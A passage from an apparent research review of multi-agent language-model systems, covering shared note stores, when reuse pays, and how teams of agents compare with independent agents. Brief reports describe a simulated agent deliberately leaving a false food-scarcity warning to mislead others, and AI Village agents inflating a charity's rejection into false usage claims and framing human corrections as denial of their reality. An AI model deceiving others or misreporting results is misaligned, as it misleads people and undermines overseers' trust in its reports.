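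Agents used the notes differently depending on the difficulty of the task. On the eleven standard tasks, they wrote about one note or skill for every twenty attempts, mostly lists of settings they had changed. Attempts in which an agent read the store produced an improvement 26 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the 24 per cent for all attempts. On the cycle-reduction task, agents wrote roughly two notes or skills for every three attempts and explained what limited the program's speed. Attempts in which an agent read the store produced an improvement 55 per cent of the time on this task, compared with 43 per cent for all attempts.

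It is easy to overestimate what a library of skills contributes. Suppose a researcher compares one long session that has a library with the best of three short sessions that have none. *SEAR* splits the difference between them into two parts:

(long session − three short sessions) + (long session with library − long session without).

Only the second part is due to the library. The first part, which comes from session length, was as large as 31.9 points in the robot experiments. A study that didn't test a long session without a library could attribute a gain to stored skills when it came entirely from the longer session.

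### What failures are worth

One run of Engram shows why a store might keep a step that made things worse. The run began with a solution that cost $772. The next agent reformulated the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers, and the cost rose to $1,104. A further attempt to improve it also failed. A later agent simplified the program until it was practical to solve, and the cost fell to $644.

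An archive that selects by score would probably have dropped this approach after the first result. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*, a blog post by one of Engram's designers, attributes the recovery to the Digest, which recorded both the new method's poor score and the agent's reason for trying it. The designers chose this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

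Records of failure also keep later agents from repeating failed attempts, and how many attempts they save depends on how agents choose what to try. Suppose there are twenty possible approaches, only one works, and any attempt at it succeeds. Agents that pick at random without knowing what has already failed need 20 attempts on average. If they can rule out earlier failures, they need 10.5, so the records save only about half the attempts.

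But copies of one model tend to prefer the same approach, and records can then save many more attempts. Suppose there are only two approaches, and 99 per cent of agents pick the one that doesn't work. Without records, it takes 100 attempts on average to reach the one that does. If the first agent records its failure, the second knows to try the other approach, and the average falls to about two.

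A record of failure can also do harm. If the right approach is hard to carry out and succeeds only one time in five, a group that never repeats a failed approach will abandon it four times out of five. Records are therefore more useful if they include how thoroughly an agent tried an approach and what went wrong. Engram's agents treat recorded failures as information and can test them again. In the cloud task, two agents had marked a variant of a standard route-finding method as ineffective, and a later agent checked this itself before abandoning the variant.

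Discarding failed attempts wastes little when the failures are random slips. In MAKER, for example, a badly formatted answer gave the next agent no information about the puzzle. Discarding them wastes a lot when the attempt took a lot of work, when other agents are likely to make the same mistake, or when part of the attempt was sound.

### When reuse pays

A stored result is worth using if finding, checking and adapting it costs less than producing it again. Let R be the cost of redoing the work, f the cost of finding and reading the stored result, v the cost of checking it and a the cost of adapting it. Let q be the chance that it turns out to be usable. An agent that looks in the store first always pays f + v. It then pays a if the result is usable and R if it isn't, so looking first is cheaper on average when

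f + v < q(R − a).

Suppose redoing a piece of work takes ten hours, while finding and checking an earlier version takes one hour and adapting it takes two. Searching the store first saves time on average if more than one in eight stored results is usable. If redoing the work took only three hours, searching first would never save time on average, even if every stored result were usable.

The condition helps explain how the systems above organise their stores. A long archive makes f large, so CORAL shows its agents a ranking of the best twenty attempts and has them condense their notes. Engram's Digest makes a result easier to find, and its Archive makes the result easier to check. Writing a record also takes effort, which is wasted if no agent reads it.

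q can be low enough that a fresh start is better. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long series of data-analysis requests, where they could build on code and intermediate results from earlier requests. Resetting this material helped when the work built on it was going badly and hurt when it was going well. Agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a series than early on, which suggests that they came to rely on the earlier work and checked less of it.

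The formula assumes that the check finds every unusable result. If an agent accepts a false result, it can lose more than R, because it may build further work on the error before anyone notices.

### How stores fail

*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation by Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin, starts with twenty agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they must find food to survive and can produce offspring. No agent lives longer than 100 time steps, but agents can leave written notes that outlast them. To study what happens when agents can't read what others have written, the researchers ran a version in which agents could write notes but not see any.

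Where agents could read the notes, they built on them repeatedly. The longest chain in a run, in which each note drew on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes. Where the notes were invisible, chains stayed short, but populations survived the longest, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 in the standard version. The researchers suggest that agents with less to read were better able to attend to survival. Similarly, populations survived only 755 steps on average when agents saw their last twenty steps instead of only the latest.

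More notes therefore don't necessarily mean better performance. The simulation had no set task for measuring performance, and a language model judged which notes built on which. Still, the result shows that the drawbacks of reading can outweigh the benefits.

Even readable notes reach only some agents. On average, 41 per cent of the agents in the writer's community read a note, but only 6 per cent of those outside it do. The AI Village had a similar problem, because its agents wrote guides for newcomers but didn't point newcomers to them.

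Other failures arise when agents summarise what they know. According to Asterisk, an agent in the AI Village has to update its memory file after every 40 actions and summarise the file when it gets too long. Summaries tend to keep the conclusions and drop the doubts attached to them. If each summary has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a particular warning, the warning has a 35 per cent chance of remaining after ten summaries.

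Summaries sometimes lose almost all of an agent's history. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes training runs in which a wrong setting caused 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary to fail. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history, repeated finished work and needed an average of 30 turns instead of 22.

Stores can also deteriorate without any such fault. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, summarises a study of about 400 runs, each lasting between 8 and 200 sessions. The study found that memory got worse through condensing, conflicts between stored records, updates to facts that had changed, and routine maintenance. Writing more records does not fix the last three causes and may add to the conflicts.

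False records are the most dangerous, because other agents treat them as evidence. Some are deliberate. A TerraLingua agent left a warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows it wanted to keep others away.

Most of the false records in the AI Village seem to have been honest mistakes. The agents once spent a day looking for a document that had never existed. When people told them so, they pointed to the logs of their search, which showed only that they had searched. One agent later described the episode in a history of the Village as a time when those in authority had denied the agents' shared reality. Any agent that read this account would have had a reason to distrust the people's correction, even though it was accurate.

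In another project, the agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply in their memory as a sign that their tool was useful, to be mentioned in future messages. Eventually they told people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. These are an observer's reports, not experiments, so they don't show how common such errors are. A link from the note to the original email would have let any later agent see that the charity had said no.

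## Agents that share results compared with the same number working alone

The fifth premise is that sharing results helps a group more than coordination and the loss of variety together hurt it. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing teams of agents with the same number of agents working alone. All the agents were identical, and the teams had no roles or leader.

The agents in a team shared a file system, and each also had a private folder for drafts. They added findings to a common log and kept shared records of scores, the approaches they had adopted, and evidence against earlier claims.

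To prevent herding, the instructions required each agent to claim a numbered slot, which the file system let only one agent take, and then declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. An agent was supposed to switch to another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then to keep one meaningful variation. A team with a shared folder but without these rules might do worse.

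### Games that agents rarely solve alone

The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and how to win. Each game has six to ten levels, and the later ones depend on what a player learned earlier. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a limited number of actions per level. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve these games easily, but a model that nearly always wins alone has little room to improve by sharing results.

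On each of the 25 public games, Park and colleagues ran 64 agents alone, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five. A game counted as solved if any agent in the group cleared every level.

| Number of agents | Solved by independent agents | Solved by a team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The five-agent teams succeeded in only four games. Among the agents working alone, six solved FT09, one solved AR25, one solved SB26 and none solved LP85. The last column below gives the coverage estimated from these solo runs with the usual estimator.

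| Game | Five independent agents | Team of five | 33 independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% | 99% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% | 52% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% | 52% |

A team of five therefore equals 33 independent agents only on average. The 33 would probably solve AR25 and SB26 more often than the team does, although each estimate rests on a single success. On LP85, adding independent agents may not help. Agents working alone failed at it 64 times, so each one's chance of solving it is probably below 5 per cent. Five independent agents would then have at most a 23 per cent chance, compared with 65 per cent for the team. On this game, the team was therefore more capable than its members, at least within the normal budget.

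On most of the other games, even the teams failed. Judged by the furthest level reached, five agents did better as a team than independently on 18 games and worse on seven, and the largest loss was less than one level. The teams' advantage grew towards the end of a game. They got within five levels of the end in 64.1 per cent of runs, compared with 52.8 per cent for five independent agents, and the ratio was much larger for complete solutions.

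Sharing also improved the typical agent. The benchmark's official score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a person needs, and gives no credit for unfinished levels. An agent working alone scored 3.8 per cent. The average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9 per cent, about the same as the best of five independent agents.

### What the teams paid

By the end of the test, a team of five had used about 24 million output tokens, nearly twice as many as five independent agents. But independent agents needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its solve rate, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five.

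The benefit of sharing appeared only after about 400,000 output tokens per agent. Until then, the independent agents were ahead because the teams had spent part of their effort on coordination and had few discoveries to share.

Park and colleagues then varied the number of actions allowed in two of the games. The budgets below are multiples of one agent's normal allowance.

| Arrangement | Total budget | LP85 solved | SB26 solved |
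|---|---|---|---|
| Team of five, normal budget each | 5 | 65% | 15% |
| Five independent agents, normal budget each | 5 | 0% | about 8% |
| One agent with five times the normal budget | 5 | at most 10% | 0% |
| Team of five, one fifth of the normal budget each | 1 | 0% | 0% |

With the same total budget, the team did better than five separate runs or one long run. But when five agents had to divide one agent's normal budget, they never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26. A single agent with the whole budget did better on both games. Each of the five had too few actions to learn much about the game, so there was little worth sharing. The payroll arithmetic does not show this effect because it is based on the assumptions that sharing has no overhead and that an agent can make a useful attempt in one round.

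### How one packing method developed

In the next task, agents wrote a program that packs irregular pieces made of small squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the pieces fill, averaged over 70 hidden test cases. Agents could submit programs and see their scores as they worked. The best published score, 0.894, came from four CORAL agents using Claude Opus 4.6.

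Sixty agents working alone and 20 teams of three each had three hours, all using Sonnet 4.6. The best solo run scored 0.883 and the best team scored 0.945. Both groups used the same number of agent-hours, so extra attempts don't explain the team's higher score. However, these top scores don't show how well a typical team did.

The logs of the winning team show how its three agents arrived at the method.

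1. Agent 1 arranged pieces in rows and then along the upper outline of the pieces already in place. Agent 2 put each piece in the lowest free position. The score stalled near 0.80 because keeping pieces low left enclosed gaps that later pieces couldn't fill.
2. Agent 1 recognised the problem and proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied squares. Its program was slow, and the score hardly moved for about half an hour.
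3. Agent 2 rebuilt the idea from Agent 1's message in the log, without reading the code, and made it faster. The score rose to nearly 0.87.
4. Agent 2 then made the program compare every orientation of each piece. This search had to fit within a limit of two seconds per test case, and it took the score past 0.90.
5. Agent 3 counted the walls of the rectangle as contact too, so that pieces also fitted snugly into edges and corners. Further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

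As in the Engram run, the agents kept an idea after a disappointing first version because they had a written explanation of it. But the idea alone was not enough, since the best solo agent also tried maximising contact, and other teams considered searching all orientations but ran into the time limit. The winning team had an advantage because one agent could improve an implementation after another agent had stalled.

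Teams kept their advantage in longer runs of up to 72 hours per agent. With Opus 4.6, the best of 12 solo agents reached 0.893, while the better of two teams of four reached 0.922. With Sonnet 4.6, the scores were 0.891 and 0.910. The teams scored higher even though the solo agents had more agent-hours in total.

In a third task, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes. The best of four independent agents got down to 3,160 bytes. A team of four got down to 1,957, although it was behind for about the first hour.

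This team came close to herding. When one agent found a promising design of 5,329 bytes, the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then worked on different parts of it, so their improvements could be combined. Later, when the team's best version was 1,970 bytes, one agent had a version of 1,993 bytes. It kept the unusual part of its own version, added another agent's method for the final layer and reached 1,959 bytes. A last rearrangement saved two more bytes. The team would have missed this combination if it had dropped every version that was behind.

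### Messages and shared records

Agents on these teams could both send messages and use each other's results, so the comparisons don't show which mattered more. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) tested the two separately in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*. In their system, three agents propose machine learning experiments and six carry them out. All nine can read a record that contains the best program so far, every result and a list of dead ends. They also comment on each other's proposed experiments in a forum before running them, and reorganise into new groups when progress stalls.

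The researchers switched off the comments but kept the record in one variation, and removed both in another, so that each agent worked alone. Three of the four tasks were to predict whether a drug blocks a heart channel called hERG, how cells signal to each other, and how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma. The fourth was to improve the training of a small language model.

| Task and measure | Record and comments | Record only | Neither |
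|---|---|---|---|
| hERG, ranking accuracy (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Cell signalling, odds ratio (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Plasma binding, correlation (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system did best on every task, but the effect of the record without comments varied by task. On cell signalling, the record alone gave almost the whole benefit. On hERG and plasma binding, agents with the record but no comments did worse than agents that shared nothing, possibly because they all built on the same leading program with no criticism to filter out weak proposals. Differences of this size could also be partly due to chance.

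Gao and colleagues matched the computing time for experiments but not the number of tokens, so the full system's discussions were not counted in the matched budget. Their comparison with Autoresearch, a single agent that repeatedly modifies a program, suggests what this extra reasoning can add. Both systems started from the same well-tuned language-model program and had the same list of dead ends. The team found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent never proposed the first change that worked for the team, a different order for one normalisation step. The team may have done better because it proposed a broader range of changes, but nine agents working independently might also have proposed a broader range than one.

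Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which hundreds of initially identical agents built devices in a simulated world with fixed materials and actions. The researchers then removed the agents and tested the population's devices against disturbances the agents had not seen. Populations that shared their work built a broader and more resilient stock of technology than the best of several isolated searches. However, isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest device.

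Such a split is plausible because sharing can reduce the variety that improves the best of N attempts, but it lets many agents build on many earlier devices, which helps produce a broad stock. Sharing can also produce a record result when reaching it takes a series of improvements, as the packing task shows. According to Envisioning, most reuse in SwarmWorld began when an agent came across an existing device, and less began with a message. This matches the large effect of the shared record on cell signalling.

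### Where sharing brought no gain

Park and colleagues' teams had no advantage over independent agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks with a final test that agents can't run while they work. Single Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 52.5 per cent of the tasks and teams of two solved 60.7 per cent, but when two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4 per cent.

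The gap between the last two figures is one and a half tasks, too small to show that sharing did harm. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they are scored on the better of their two results in the final test, while a team submits only one. Someone without that test who chose between the two independent results at random would be right about 52.5 per cent of the time, less often than with the team's result.

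Still, the tasks gave agents little help in judging each other's progress. One task was to set up a mailing list. The test available to the agents checked only whether people could subscribe, while the final test also checked whether they received announcements and could unsubscribe. A team could therefore wrongly agree that it had finished.

Letting agents send messages also brought no gain in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026). A lead agent received a finished program without its source code and had to write a new one that behaved the same way. It could give parts of the job to worker agents, which reported back when they finished. When the researchers let all the agents send messages during the work, teams using the two stronger versions of GPT-5.6 scored about the same as before, and those using the cheapest version lost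 4.4 to 7.1 points.

In the teams with the strongest model and detailed instructions, 84 per cent of the messages went to the lead, which would receive each worker's results anyway. Workers sent each other less than one message per task. The teams without messages also shared results, so the experiment measures the value of extra messages during the work and doesn't compare teams with independent agents.

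In the same study, teams of the strongest model outperformed a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, and the same money would have paid for several independent attempts. The teams were also slower, taking 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent if the lead waited for its workers and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long if it kept working. When the lead kept working without detailed instructions, the score fell by about six points, because the lead often acted on partial results or finished before its workers did.

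When Samway and colleagues told the lead to use workers only for planning, it spent half as much as a lead that used workers at every stage and got the same score. It made 674 assignments over the 200 tasks, compared with 1,624 for the other lead. The planning workers explored different parts of the original program's behaviour, so their reports gave the lead new information.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of group and found both large gains and large losses. The comparison covered 260 combinations, using six sets of tasks and models from three developers. In one kind of group, the agents worked in isolation and pooled their outputs. In the others, they communicated directly, through a central coordinator or in both ways. Each group had the same total computation as the single agent, so each member had less.

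Groups with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent in financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question. In web research, agents that communicated directly did 9.2 per cent better. On a planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of group did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent can see the whole history of its work, but agents in a group have to compress theirs into messages, which takes tokens and loses detail.

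The largest loss in planning came from the agents that worked in isolation. This is stronger evidence against dividing a fixed budget among several agents than against letting them share results. Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent solved more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, because the little improvement still possible did not make up for the overhead of coordination. This threshold is only a rough guide, since their statistical model accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in results.

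*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams that had to agree on an answer without a checker. Four different models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. In one condition, the researchers told the team which member had the most expertise on that question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each benchmark.

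| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert unknown | Team, expert named | At least one member correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro, general knowledge | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA, short facts | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

The study's headline result is that teams fall short of their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent. The comparison is with the last column, the score of someone who always knows which member to trust. Teams that did not know which member was the expert scored only 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four benchmarks, but 10.5 points below it in mathematics. Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five.

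Teams did much worse on exercises from research on human groups. In one exercise, agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent, the expert, had information from NASA's own ranking. The team's error was about 80 per cent larger than the expert's, even when everyone knew who the expert was. In one discussion, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent proposed moving it up slightly as a compromise. Such compromises were correlated with worse results, and deference to the expert with better ones. Compromising also made the teams robust when one member tried to sabotage the ranking. These exercises used older, cheaper models.

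In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), each agent tried to maximise its own reward and could spend part of its token budget studying procedures that other agents had developed. The agents did build on each other's procedures, but populations that shared them did no better than independent agents that used the same number of tokens. This result is harder to explain by the lack of a checker.

### Whether checks and budgets explain the difference

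Park and colleagues propose that sharing pays when agents can check whether a result is real progress and when each agent has enough budget to explore. Their reasoning generalises the earlier comparison of private and shared folders. If agent i needs time X_ij for stage j, the finishing times are:

T_independent = min over i of (sum over j of X_ij)

T_team = sum over j of (min over i of X_ij).

In this model, the team never takes longer than the independent agents, and it usually takes less time when the task has several stages. If agents can't recognise any progress before the end, the task has only one stage and both take the same time. Herding reduces the team's advantage. If k agents search like only g separate groups, the expected time for m stages rises from m/(kλ) to m/(gλ), where λ is the rate at which one agent completes a stage. In the payroll example, ten agents that behave like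 three would need about 74 rounds instead of 31.

The table compares the two conditions with the results.

| Experiment | Feedback during the work | Budget for each agent | Effect of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Levels cleared | Normal | Large gain |
| ARC-AGI-3, small budget | Levels cleared | One fifth of normal | Loss against one agent |
| Packing, digit recognition | Score | Hours or days | Gain |
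| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Incomplete tests | Normal | No gain over two attempts |
| Gao and colleagues, record and comments | Score | Matched experiments | Gain on all four tasks |
| Gao and colleagues, record only | Score | Matched experiments | Two gains, two losses |
| Samway and colleagues, added messages | Original program's behaviour | Not fixed | None, or a loss |
| Kim and colleagues, planning | Response of the environment | Divided | Loss against one agent |
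| Kim and colleagues, finance | Response of the environment | Divided | Large gain against one agent |
| Pappu and colleagues, expert unknown | None | Four rounds | Slightly to clearly below best member |
| *From Solo to Social Learning* | Reward | Divided between studying and acting | None |

The proposal fits most of these results, but the two conditions are not always necessary. The financial analysis groups gained even though they split one agent's budget between them, probably because they could divide the question into parts. Such division of labour can help even when there is no series of discoveries to share.

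The conditions are also not always sufficient. Agents with a score and a shared record still lost on two of Gao and colleagues' tasks. The agents in *From Solo to Social Learning* had rewards to guide them, but the paper still suggests training agents to balance their own exploration against observing others. The added messages in the coding teams failed because they mostly contained what the lead would learn anyway. SwarmWorld fits only in part, since its agents could see which devices worked, yet sharing gave no clear advantage for the strongest device. Sharing seems to also require, at least, that agents keep exploring different approaches and that what they share is new to the recipient.

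Task difficulty could also explain why the results on ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench differ. Working alone, Sonnet 4.6 solved fewer than 1 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games but more than half of the Terminal-Bench tasks. The Terminal-Bench rate is above the threshold past which Kim and colleagues found that groups tend to do worse than a single agent. Teams may have gained less on Terminal-Bench because a single agent was already good at it, and test quality may have mattered less.

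The evidence for the budget condition is stronger, because Park and colleagues changed the budget but kept the games and model the same. A similar test of the other condition would give identical teams the same task with and without access to a score. In the closest experiment, Pappu and colleagues named the expert on each question. They chose the expert partly by which models had answered correctly, so naming it gave the teams an imperfect check on their answers. This raised the teams' results by 7 to 12 points on four benchmarks and made no difference on the fifth.

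## How large the group should be and who should see whose work

If sharing results helps five agents, a group of fifty might do better still, though each new member gives the others more to read and may only copy an idea the group already has. Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect by arranging the same number of agents in different ways.

### A hundred agents in three arrangements

All the agents in the main comparison ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small fixed model. On most tasks, they had twelve hours to improve a solution that a program could score. The twelve tasks included writing fast programs for graphics chips, filling gaps in a computer-checked proof and locating the source of groundwater pollution. One hundred agents could work individually, in ten separate teams of ten or as one team, and only the best solution from each arrangement counted.

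Each member of a team had its own workspace and shared a forum with the others. Teams had no roles and no leader. The members' instructions suggested posting clear successes and failures, with the exact change and the score, and checking the forum before each new experiment, but reading and posting were optional.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks. The table shows seven of the twelve, including both exceptions. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

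| Task | Best of 10 agents alone | One team of ten | Best of 100 agents alone | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Attention program for a graphics chip | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Locating groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying nodes in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
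| Choosing which data to label | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Text-generation program for a graphics chip | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

The ten teams scored 27 per cent higher than the 100 separate agents, averaged over all twelve tasks. Without the formal proof, the average gain is 12 per cent. But the proof also shows the teams' advantage most clearly, because the average team of ten did better than the best of the 100 agents working alone. The same was true of the attention program, where eight of the ten teams beat the best separate agent.

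The last two rows are the exceptions. On the text-generation program, almost every attempt failed and no working version existed for several hours, so agents had few successes to share. On the data-labelling task, the difference was tiny. The lack of an official score until the deadline doesn't by itself explain this, because the ten teams won by 9 per cent on another task that also withheld the score.

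The figures for 100 agents are less certain than they look. Each task had only ten or eleven teams of ten, so the best of ten teams is close to a single observation. The comparison at 50 agents, where the teams won on eleven of twelve tasks, is more reliable because it averages over every way of choosing five teams from the pool. The teams also had an advantage in tokens, because their members used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many as agents working alone, depending on the task.

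Wang and colleagues ran larger teams on four tasks. A single team's score rose unevenly as the team grew, then fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 agents. With 100 agents in total, ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately. On one of those two, mapping underground rock from gravity measurements, the team of 100 scored 27.5, the best separate agent 33.1 and the best of the ten teams 34.6.

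These large teams were expensive, so there were only one or two runs at each of the two largest sizes. If 64 and 100 agents were equally good, all four scores would be lower for 100 agents by chance about one time in sixteen. The forum also worked differently for these teams, listing only unread posts and the newest hundred titles, which may have made older results harder to find. The evidence that a team of 100 makes poor use of its members is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it performs worse than a team of 64.

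Intermediate sizes did best on all four tasks, but the best size varied.

| Arrangement of 100 agents | Classifying nodes | Attention program |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents alone | 81.5 | 11.8 |
| Twenty teams of five | 77.6 | 13.9 |
| Ten teams of ten | 95.1 | 16.5 |
| Two teams of 50 | 100.0 | 14.5 |

A team can also be too small to help. On the node task, teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, while the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6.

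### The trade-off as a formula

Wang and colleagues explain these results by applying the expected-maximum formula to whole teams:

V ≈ μ_k + σ_k√(2 ln(B/k)).

V is the expected score of the best team, B is the total number of agents available and k is the number of agents in each team, so B/k is the number of teams. The first term, μ_k, is the average score of a team of k agents, which rises when working together makes a typical team better. The second term is the gain from having several teams to choose from. In it, σ_k is the standard deviation of the teams' scores, and the square root is roughly how many standard deviations above the average the best team will score.

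With k = 1, the formula describes separate agents, which have the lowest average but offer the widest choice. With k = B, there is one team, and the second term disappears because the logarithm of 1 is zero. A single large team may do very well or very badly, and the user has no other team's result to choose instead.

On the node classification task, a single agent averaged 52.1 (standard deviation 11.8) and a team of ten averaged 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). The calculation below replaces the square root with the exact gains, which are 2.51 standard deviations for the best of 100 and 1.54 for the best of ten.

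- For 100 separate agents, the expected best is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or about 82.
- For ten teams of ten, it is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or about 92.

The measured scores were 81.5 for the best of 100 agents and 95.1 for the best of ten teams. Choosing the best adds about 30 points with 100 agents and only 13 with ten teams, but the average team scores 27 points higher than the average agent. A single team of 100 would have to average 92 to match the forecast for the ten teams.

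The formula also gives a reason to keep teams moderate in size. If the standard deviation stays the same as teams grow, combining 100 agents into ten teams gives up 0.97 standard deviations of selection gain, and combining those ten teams into one gives up another 1.54. To be worthwhile, the second step has to raise the average by more than the first, even though each new member probably adds less by then.

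A larger budget favours larger teams. With a budget of 20 agents, teams of ten are worth forming only if they raise the average by at least 1.30 standard deviations, but with 1,000 agents the threshold falls to 0.73. The experiments roughly followed this pattern. On three of eight tasks, the best team size was between two and six with a budget of 20 to 30 agents, and ten with a budget of 50. On the other five tasks, the best size did not depend on the budget in this range. It was three to five on three of them and ten on the other two.

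The same reasoning explains why separate agents stop improving sooner. With 20 agents, the user can choose from 20 scores if they work alone, or two if they work in teams of ten. A third team raises the expected best score much more than a twenty-first agent does. Although the team uses ten times as many agents, the gain per agent under the formula is still about twice as large. The measured gains per extra agent were 1.27 per cent in teams and 0.64 per cent working alone.

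### Where the formula goes wrong

For each of 12 tasks, Wang and colleagues used the formula to predict whether ten teams of ten would beat 100 separate agents. The prediction was right for nine tasks. For the other three, the formula predicted that the teams would lose, but they won.

| Task | Predicted gain from teams | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Placing advertisements on a grid | −28.0% | +0.7% |
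| Designing a stiff beam | −17.5% | +1.7% |
| Mapping rock from gravity measurements | −1.4% | +4.6% |

The largest error comes from assuming that scores follow a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. In the advertising task, some agents scored far below the rest. This raised the standard deviation to 17.9 points, and the formula assumes that scores spread equally far upwards. It forecast that the best of 100 separate agents would score about 107, on a scale that stops at 100. The actual best was 77.3. For the beam, it forecast 14.3, and the best agent reached 11.5.

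On the gravity task the two forecasts were nearly equal, so a small error was enough to reverse their order. The formula can also be badly wrong about the size of a gain even when it gets the direction right. It predicted a gain of 0.8 per cent for the attention program, but the measured gain was 39.8 per cent, because the results of agents working alone clustered just below a limit that the teams exceeded.

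Wang and colleagues suggest using a few trial runs to estimate the average and standard deviation of each arrangement, then using the formula to decide whether teams are worth the resources they use. This is risky when some runs fail completely, as they often do with weak agents. In this study, most errors made teams look worse than they were.

The value of teams also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams of ten led at every budget on only three of eight tasks and tied with separate agents on three others. Separate agents led by about one point on the formal proof, and they led on a security task until both arrangements reached the maximum score. As Kim and colleagues also found, groups add less when a single agent already does well.

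### Managers and leaders

Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. The workers could not communicate with each other. On all three tasks reported, these managed teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents at every budget. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the forum teams' average of 76.5.

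Workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. But the experiment both added a manager and removed direct communication, so a manager on a team that kept its forum might do less harm. The tasks matter too, since groups with a coordinator did well at financial analysis in experiments by Kim and colleagues.

Forum teams seldom produced a leader of their own. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 runs. In one of these runs, an agent on a team of five took charge eight minutes after a teammate's breakthrough. It divided up the possible settings, settled a disagreement with a single test and said who should try each next step. The others mostly followed its instructions. It also told one teammate to hold back, which cut that agent's rate of submissions by more than half for about fifty minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten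 teams of its size.

### How the task limits the useful size

Some work has to happen in order, and extra agents can't shorten it. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, report that teams of language models follow the laws that govern many computers working together, and that the structure of the task sets those laws. A well-known example is Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence, n agents can finish at most

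1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one. With a tenth of the work in sequence, ten agents are at most 5.3 times as fast as one and a hundred are 9.2 times as fast. No group, however large, can be more than ten times as fast.

The useful group size may also change during a task. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) uses simulated tasks to estimate roughly which structure suits a group. A typical task has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and an agent can start a step only when the earlier steps it builds on are complete. Chai fitted the pattern of connections between steps to two real searches for better ways to train AI models, one for a language model and one for an image generator.

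Each step in the simulation is a variant of an earlier one. Steps that brought a large improvement get more variants, and some steps combine several earlier ones. Near the start, about five in six variants improve on the step they came from, but only about one in three do in the last layer. The last steps also take ten times as long as the first.

With these settings, one agent would take roughly 3,000 times as long to finish every step of a typical task as to finish the first step. The longest chain of dependent steps takes about 94 times as long as the first step, so a group of any size could be at most about 33 times as fast as one agent. The widest layers have nearly 90 steps, enough to occupy a large group, but the last layer has only three or four.

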